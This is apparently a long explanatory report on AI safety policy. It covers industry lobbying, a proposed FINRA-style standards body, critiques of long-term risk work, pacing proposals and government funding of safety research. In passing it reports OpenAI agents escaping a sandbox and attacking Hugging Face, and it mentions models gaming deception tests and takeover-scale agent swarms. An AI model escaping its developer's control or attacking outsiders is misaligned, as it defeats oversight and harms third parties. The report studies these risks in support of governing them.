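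Industry donors have taken these arguments into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns but cannot donate to candidates), began in August 2025 with more than $100m from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Hashim and Irwin, who are critical of the group, report that it supported overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4m, including $8.2m against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25m donation after OpenAI staff protested.

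### How a self-regulatory organisation would work

A self-regulatory organisation is a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, usually under a government agency's supervision. The proposed model for AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes.

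FINRA is less private than this suggests. Federal law authorises it, and most firms that trade securities for the public have to join. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026), emphasises that FINRA can design its own rules but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve them. FINRA's inspectors then check that firms comply. Firms that break the rules can face fines or expulsion, and can appeal to the SEC.

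Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent in July 2026. In the version set out by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model. Smaller models are exempt.
2. The developer submits its frontier model for review up to 30 days before release.
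3. Testers look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, for deception and for attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
4. The developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses that appear after release.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling in the United States, wherever the model comes from.

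Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish models that anyone can download and change. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every three months, which addresses the worry about locking in bad practice. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

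Several of his rivals praised the idea, and Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. The Treasury helped develop a similar plan under which the body would report to the SEC. Kahn says no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations. The SEC is otherwise an awkward choice, because it regulates securities and has no special knowledge of pathogens or computer attacks.

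OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They planned to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on another publication's account.

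| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC approves its rules | Federal oversight | None |
| Main work | Licensing and inspecting brokers | Testing frontier models before release | Standards for testing, incident reports and outside auditors |
| Penalty for failure | Fines or expulsion | No sale in the US, once tests become compulsory | Not announced |

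Without legislation, the body might be unable to do its most useful work. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint decision to hold back new products could look like a cartel. Le360 reported that even a body created by the industry alone would need legislation for this reason. President Trump's encouragement to the companies to meet and set standards does not change competition law.

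### Why a developer cannot be the only judge

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to believe the model is safe enough to sell. Even honest staff may give it the benefit of the doubt. If they are wrong, most of the harm falls on other people. Developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to design tests and provide evidence, but it does not make them impartial about the results.

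Industry oversight has had problems in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, which undermined public trust when the crisis came. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board, but critics still find it lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn reports that FINRA, which can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", gave the label to no firm in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG had found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms that bring lawsuits over investments, so it has an interest in the matter, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

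An AI body would be harder to keep independent than FINRA, which has thousands of members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* envisages starting with six members. If they shared the cost equally, any one could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the budget. Outsiders would also find leniency harder to prove. SLCG could count complaints against brokers, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes to show that a body has been passing dangerous models.

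The proposed remedies use the companies' expertise but take away their control over safety judgments. The July paper from the Council on Foreign Relations recommends that companies fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further and favoured a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) gives self-regulatory bodies a narrow role alongside public oversight.

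Hassabis's design also has a gap that better governance would not close. It tests models shortly before release, but the model that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox was still internal. A developer could obey every rule about releases and still lose control of a system it had never released. Kahn points out that a model built only for a government or an army would also go unreviewed.

### The facts on which each position depends

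The security-first position depends on whether a loss of control would give warning. If systems fail in small, visible ways long before they can do great damage, an agency can start with known weapons risks and widen its work as evidence arrives. The OpenAI case supports this, since the failure was visible and limited. But OpenAI chose to disclose it. Outside evaluators mostly see what companies allow, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time, so a government might miss a warning even if there was one.

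A central question for the industry-led position is whether companies would obey their own industry body if it told them to delay a valuable product. No frontier AI body has yet given such an instruction. Anthropic disabled models and OpenAI changed one in 2026, but both were responding to the government.

The China argument depends on how much safety work would slow American companies and how large their lead is. A 30-day review need not stop development, because a company can keep building its next model while outsiders test the last one. If development did stop, the review would use up a twelfth of a one-year lead, or all of a one-month lead. A long pause in training would delay companies far more, so people who accept the review could reasonably oppose the pause.

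## Two critiques: present harms come first, and soft measures are too weak

Two other groups criticize public work on long-term AI safety. One puts present harms first, and the other wants binding limits on developers. Both distrust the AI companies and oppose letting them write their own rules.

### The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues who had written a well-known paper with her on the dangers of language models objected in a public statement. They argued that the letter focused on imagined futures instead of what companies were already doing: exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, spreading synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands.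 They also criticized talk of powerful digital minds because they thought it drew attention away from the people who build and sell the systems and should answer for them.

Warnings of catastrophe may even help AI companies. A firm that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Its executives can then appear before legislators as experts on the danger and influence the rules that will govern the firm.

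The harms these critics point to are often mundane. A woman loses a flat because a screening program wrongly marks her as a bad tenant, or the police arrest a man because a face-recognition system mistakes him for someone else. A regulator could deal with such cases now, through audits and a right of appeal. If it has ten investigators and a minister moves five of them to study loss of control over AI, it will investigate roughly half as many complaints.

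The editors of *Nature* took a similar view in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), contend that influential governance agendas overlook well-documented social, economic and environmental harms.

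Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, raised a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They accepted that humanity faces such risks, but complained that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers had decided which ones matter. They argued that much of the field assumed the best future is vast and technologically advanced. People who share that ideal may accept dangers in pursuing it that most of the public would refuse. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction without tying it to any one moral theory, and the public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.

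This complaint applies to some of the work behind the public-duty view. The Future of Humanity Institute's 10% estimate, for example, came from people at a conference on global risks. But the complaint is about who makes the judgment, so it doesn't count against the state making it. A government can consult a representative sample of citizens more easily than a private institute can, and it has to answer to voters at elections.

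### Does fear of catastrophe push out other concerns?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step in the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Even if such talk coincides with more hype and investment, critics must show that it caused the hype and investment, and that these led people to neglect present harms. The rush of investment that ChatGPT attracted may instead have made people worry about extinction. Companies also have their own reasons to care about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

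Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more than existential risks did. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

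This is good evidence about what happens when someone reads a headline, but weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry about two things without neglecting either, but a minister has to divide a budget and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

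The changes of 2025 offer only rough evidence. The British institute dropped its work on bias, as the critics would have predicted, but in favour of crime and national security. In the United States, official interest in both bias and long-term risk fell. Economic growth and security seem to have drawn more of ministers' attention than the risk of extinction did.

Campaigners for AI safety have their own reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise public concern more than warnings of extinction, which they say have not produced lasting public pressure.

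Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyber-attacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The leading concerns were therefore a mixture of present and future harms.

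It has also become less apt to call the existential-risk narrative "largely speculative", as Hoes and Gilardi did in April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called behaviour of this kind a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The incident showed that AI agents can escape their developer's control and attack outsiders, but human extinction is still an extrapolation from events in which, so far, no one has been hurt.

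The attacks also fit the present-harms argument. Hugging Face was a real victim, and one can blame the hacks on careless companies as much as on uncontrollable machines. Gebru and her co-authors would presumably say OpenAI should answer for what its product did.

### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI, like electricity or the internet, to be very important but to change society slowly, because businesses, laws and habits take decades to adapt. People would have time to correct mistakes and could keep control. They also recognise that experts disagree deeply about the future, so they look for policies that would help no matter who is right.

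Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a swindler, so training a model to refuse does little good. Email filters and bank checks can stop the swindler whichever model he used. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a society that depends on a few companies suffers badly when one of them fails.

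In practice they agree with much of the public-duty view. Their recommendations include more research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They differ mainly over restrictions on developers, which they expect would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Resilience works better against some dangers than others. In computer security, defenders who get a new model early can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, point to a US programme that gives defenders 30 days' early access. But they doubt that this would work in biology, where nobody can patch the human body and countermeasures may take too long to develop. Good air filters and protective equipment would reduce the damage from an engineered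 virus, but its release would still be unacceptable, so a government that relied on resilience would still want to stop some models from helping to design one.

Reducing present harms may also make a catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if false stories spread by AI had destroyed trust in health officials. Money spent on reliable public information could therefore reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Aligning more capable systems would still require separate research, so some competition for funds would remain.

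### The case for limits

Supporters of binding limits first point to the speed of AI progress. A research grant may take three years to produce results. According to Fist and Khan, the length of software task that AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks about 35 times as long by the time the grant produced results. METR, which made the measurements, reported a faster rate in its January 2026 figures, with a doubling every 89 days since 2024.

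Research also does not remove the pressure to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises the view of the people building the systems: "No single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." A voluntary code does not change that, so supporters of limits want a rule that binds every developer.

The broadest demand for such a rule is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people signed early on, including five Nobel laureates and figures from the political left and right. Requiring public support is one answer to Cremer and Kemp's question about who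 should decide. The ban would also need a research programme, because scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is safe unless somebody studies the question.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

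An official applying that definition would have to judge what a model could do before anyone had finished building it. The temporary pause avoids this difficulty by stopping all the most advanced work, which also prevents whatever good that work would have done. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), but President Trump could still veto the bill. He told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

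### The case for pacing

Many people inside AI companies want something between a ban and business as usual. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They believed that AI might soon do most AI research by itself, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow this if necessary. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

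By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

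Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from models that could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Current models can do both, and he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that a slowdown without that research would only delay the danger.

In November he proposed what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main elements:

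- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model;
- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it makes more capable models.

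The rules on internal use would cover the unreleased models that Hassabis's plan left out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, replied that progress could still accelerate dramatically under these rules. Some arithmetic supports him. If building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow up to four new generations a year, and a 60-day wait up to six. That would rule out the weekly or daily leaps Fist and Khan worry about, but it might not leave enough time to understand each model before the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

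Other critics doubt that the rules would work at any speed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official tests might only give risky development official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but criticized Anthropic's record. He said the one federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect its lead. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

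### Preparing for a slowdown without starting one

In its report responding to the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress takes the danger seriously but does not recommend slowing down yet. Its researchers found evidence that AI is taking over AI research. In one test on an open safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in overall progress as of August 2026. Shortages of data or computing power might also prevent an acceleration.

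The institute would first decide which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this version of pacing, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Most preparation would be worth its cost even if the danger proved small. The institute wants at least $84m a year for US CAISI, better defences against cyber-attacks and epidemics, and technology for checking what a data centre is doing. Such checks matter because trust is low, and neither the United States nor China would limit its own research on the other's word alone. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.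 Fist and Khan also fear that an unprepared government would respond to a disaster with crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

These proposals would fund research, early warning and expert staff, which is close to what the public-duty advocates asked for. Fist and colleagues remain unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, especially if regulators applied it badly. Supporters of immediate limits agree that governments should prepare, but think there may be no time to act once the evidence is clear. The institute has not yet said where its thresholds should lie, and if AI does begin to improve itself rapidly, they could be crossed while a government is still debating where to set them.

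## Whether enough safety research would be done without public money

AI companies already pay for safety research that helps them sell their products. Advocates of public funding therefore have to show that companies and charities leave important research undone, and that grants would pay for it rather than replace private money. Private spending is large and probably growing, but the published figures don't separate research that companies have good reason to do from research they might prefer to avoid.

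### Who gains from each kind of research

Public grants add little to work that customers will pay for, such as training a model to follow instructions or to resist users who try to trick it.

A developer will build tests to evaluate its own models, but it has less reason to publish them or find out whether they work on other developers' models. Theoretical research offers an even smaller return, because a mathematical account of when training produces unintended goals might take ten years and never improve a particular product.

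Companies have the least reason to pay for work that might show a product should not be released. Suppose a $5m study has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would delay a new model by three months and cost $2bn in sales. The study's expected cost to the company is $205m, nearly all of it from the possible delay. The company may still pay for the study if it thinks the fault would cost it more later, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, but it has much less reason to do so if the fault would harm strangers instead.

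Developers sometimes accept such costs. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, according to the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Both delays also concerned security, where a failure can hurt the developer as well as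 outsiders, so they are weaker evidence of how developers would handle dangers that would hurt only other people.

### What researchers publish

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified each paper as about safety or not, based on its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3% of the total) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, even though NeurIPS had not yet taken place that year.

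Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which searches a far wider range of publications, found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which added data for 2023, reported an especially big jump that year, from a very low base.

The topics of the conference papers partly fit the prediction about who gains. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 1,240 (53%) are in four areas close to what developers need for their products: alignment training, safeguards, resistance to misleading inputs, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 94 papers (4%) cover tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study the fault). The most theoretical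 area, agent foundations, has 27 papers.

Interpretability is an exception, because it offers developers little immediate profit but is the largest area, with 657 papers, perhaps because university researchers can do much of it on small, freely available models. Conference papers are also an incomplete record, since researchers publish a large part of their safety work as reports, preprints and blog posts. The conferences accepted only nine papers on control, for example, which may understate the work in that area.

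The same study found that Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the total. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers and the next most credited, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Acknowledgments don't show how much anyone spent, but published research depends heavily on one charitable funder.

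About 1,700 papers had no known link to the safety organisations and funders on the study's list. Ordinary government science grants to universities probably supported some of them. If so, public money already funds part of the field, though it isn't labelled as safety funding, and nobody can observe what the field would look like without that money.

### Money and computing power

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4bn between 2013 and 2024, including about $5.9bn in 2024. US private investment in AI was $285.9bn in 2025, nearly 50 times the government's 2024 spending. Neither the public nor the private figures separate safety research from other AI work. The Department of Defense accounted for about three-quarters of the contract money in 2024, and most of the grants came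 from the health department and the National Science Foundation.

Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93bn on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to roughly $356m. The true figure could be well above or below this, because one week may not be typical and internal use includes more than research. Salaries would add to the total. Anthropic warned that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says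 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Even so, $356m is more than four times the annual funding that the Institute for Progress wants for US CAISI. Governments are unlikely to match the developers' total spending, so they have to choose work that the developers neglect.

### Why the published ratios disagree

The figures above give very different answers to the question of how much other AI work there is for each unit of safety work:

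| What someone counts | Safety share | Other work per unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at three conferences, 2019 | 0.3% | 332 |
| Papers at the same conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | 11 |
| AI papers in general, 2017–22 | About 2% | 49 |
| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 16 |
| The part of that computing used by AI-run research | 12% | 7 |
| Anthropic's whole computing bill, first half of 2026 (rough estimate) | 4% | 24 |

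Ghaffary described Anthropic's 6% to 12% as the share of its "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring", which changes the figure's meaning. "Computing resources" is a larger total because it includes computing for customers, and "safety monitoring" is a narrower purpose because monitoring is only one part of safety.

How a company defines safety matters just as much. Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. A company that counted all its alignment training as safety could report a much higher safety share without changing its work. Headcounts have the same weakness, since an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be counted as either safety or capability staff.

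The most extreme ratios come from dividing all investment in AI by a small part of the safety effort. If charities gave $100m to safety research, for example, dividing the $285.9bn of private investment by that amount would give a ratio of almost 2,900 to one. This would count the companies' data centres but leave out their safety staff. Policymakers should ignore any ratio whose author does not explain what each figure includes.

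### The one-third proposal

The best-known spending target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024. The paper asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This target is broader than long-term safety, because "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy. For Anthropic, a third of $5.93bn would have been about $2bn in six months, more than five times the rough estimate of what it spent on safety computing.

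OpenAI had made a different kind of promise in 2023, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes as 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years on aligning superintelligence. Because this amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If the total quadrupled, the share would fall from 20% to 5%.

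Recent proposals focus more on computing power than on budgets. The AI Futures Project wants developers to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect, and the Institute for Progress's threshold plan would also redirect computing power. Outsiders can check the use of computing power more easily than budgets because a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder.

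Nobody has shown that a third is the right amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a developer that initially uses 5% of its computing power for safety and has an assumed 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer moves more computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, the chance falls to 51% and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on an assumption about how well safety research works, which is what a funder would want to know.

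### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models, and found that many safety scores rose with capability and the computing power used in training. For example, a larger model might do better on a test of truthfulness because it knows more facts. A developer could then present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

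Funders can check whether a safety score rises with capability. If it does, companies will probably improve it without help; otherwise, somebody has to pay for separate research. But past correlations may not last, and a more capable model could score better on a deception test because it has learned to recognise the test rather than because it is more honest.

Public money spent on research that advances both safety and capability could also speed up the technology its funders are worried about. Refusing to fund any such research would be too strict, since methods that make models follow instructions are both commercially valuable and necessary for alignment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats this overlap as a source of uncertainty. In its simulations, a developer loses little by committing to a fixed safety share in advance, unless the safety work also advances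 capability. Grant-makers could reasonably ask applicants how much their project would help someone build a stronger model, and expect a larger safety benefit from projects that would help a lot.

### Crowding out

If a government gives £10m to a project on which a company would otherwise have spent £4m, the project gains only £6m. A new public programme may also have to compete for researchers. If only 1,000 people were qualified and nobody could train more, the programme would raise their pay or move them between projects without increasing the amount of research. Moving them might still be worthwhile if they left work on product reliability to study deception by AI systems.

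The conference papers suggest that the supply of researchers can grow over several years. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had such a link, so most of the growth came from people outside the established groups. This does not show that grants attracted them, since many may have joined because of the general excitement about language models.

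Crowding out should be least serious for research that companies would rather not pay for. A public programme might still replace money from charities, but that would be less of a loss because the charities could spend it on other neglected problems. Public money can also increase private research by training researchers or paying for shared tools that make private projects cheaper.

### Automated safety researchers

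AI models outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem in the Anthropic experiment that the Institute for Progress cited. According to Soni, by August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. If such agents can do useful safety work, private capacity for safety research could grow much faster than the number of trained people. The main limits would then be computing power and access to the best models, both of which developers control.

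One experiment on one problem does not show that agents can decide which dangers to investigate. People also have to check the results, because the models doing the research might be misaligned.

Automating research does little to change what a company wants to know. In the earlier example, if agents cut the cost of the study from $5m to $50,000, the company's expected cost would fall only from $205m to about $200m, because the possible delay would cost as much as before. Cheap automated research could therefore greatly increase the supply of safety work that helps sales while leaving the rest almost as neglected as it is now.

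### What data would settle the dispute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers share figures on how they allocate computing power, and the company plans to let independent evaluators verify its own figures. Testing whether public money is necessary would also require figures on salaries, and every developer would have to use the same definitions and distinguish work on product reliability from work that could delay a release. It would also help to know how much of its safety research each company published.

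Governments could use their own records to measure how often public grants replace private or charitable funds. A funding agency could follow 100 applicants who narrowly missed a grant and count how many found other money for the same project. If 80 did, the agency's grants were mostly replacing other funds rather than paying for research that would not otherwise have happened.

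## How governments fund safety research and what the money has produced

Governments pay for AI safety research through open grants, directed programmes, their own laboratories, prizes, computing credits and funds shared with other donors. Britain has tried most of these. Its Alignment Project, a £27m fund open to researchers worldwide, is the clearest example of how such a programme works. Nearly all the money is recent, so there is much more evidence about who received it than about what they discovered.

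### Ways to pay

In an open grant competition, an agency describes a problem and researchers propose ways to solve it. This suits a field where nobody knows which idea will work, because the agency can fund many at once. However, 60 separate teams may produce results that do not fit together.

A directed programme starts from one goal. A director divides the work into parts and hires a team for each. This makes sense when the goal is to build a tool whose parts have to work together. If the director's plan is wrong, or the technology overtakes it, the whole programme suffers.

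A government laboratory employs its own researchers, so it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Companies may let it test models that outsiders cannot see, and ministers can get answers from it the same week.

A prize pays only for success, so the sponsor has to define success in advance. A government could offer £1m for a program that finds 95% of the faults judges have planted in a set of models. It could not sensibly offer the same sum for making superintelligence safe, because the judges would not know how to recognise a winner. Britain's new £15m AI Challenge Prize avoids this difficulty by starting with practical health problems, and has little to do with long-term safety.

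Computing credits let researchers use a cloud company's machines for free. They are useful for experiments that no university could afford, but researchers cannot use them to pay salaries. Credits worth £1m are therefore not equivalent to £1m in cash, and they may cost the donor less than that because some of the machines would otherwise stand idle.

In a pooled fund, several donors share one application process, so researchers write one proposal instead of ten. A small country can support a large programme without hiring people to run it. Pooling also helps with the problem in the earlier worked example, where a government that counted only its own citizens' losses would refuse to pay for work that benefited the whole world.

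### The Alignment Project, step by step

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project's partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5m in computing credits. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, and total funding had reached £27m.

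OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. It told reporters that its gift would not influence which projects won, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But a fund that supports research into the dangers of companies' products has to take care not to depend on those companies' gifts.

*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the fund's two broad questions. How can people prevent an AI system from doing dangerous things even when it tries to? And how can they design a system that does not try? AISI broke these questions down by academic discipline so that a mathematician or a psychologist who had never worked on AI could find a problem to start from.

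The selection process had four steps, which AISI described in UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. AISI checked that they were eligible, then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. Each shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve the plan and the budget.
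3. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each donor could also score them by its own criteria.
4. Successful applicants signed a funding agreement. They receive their money monthly, after they have done the work and reported on it, and write a final report that AISI checks against the agreed outcomes.

According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. The successful applicants were in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and the £27m total averages £450,000 per project.

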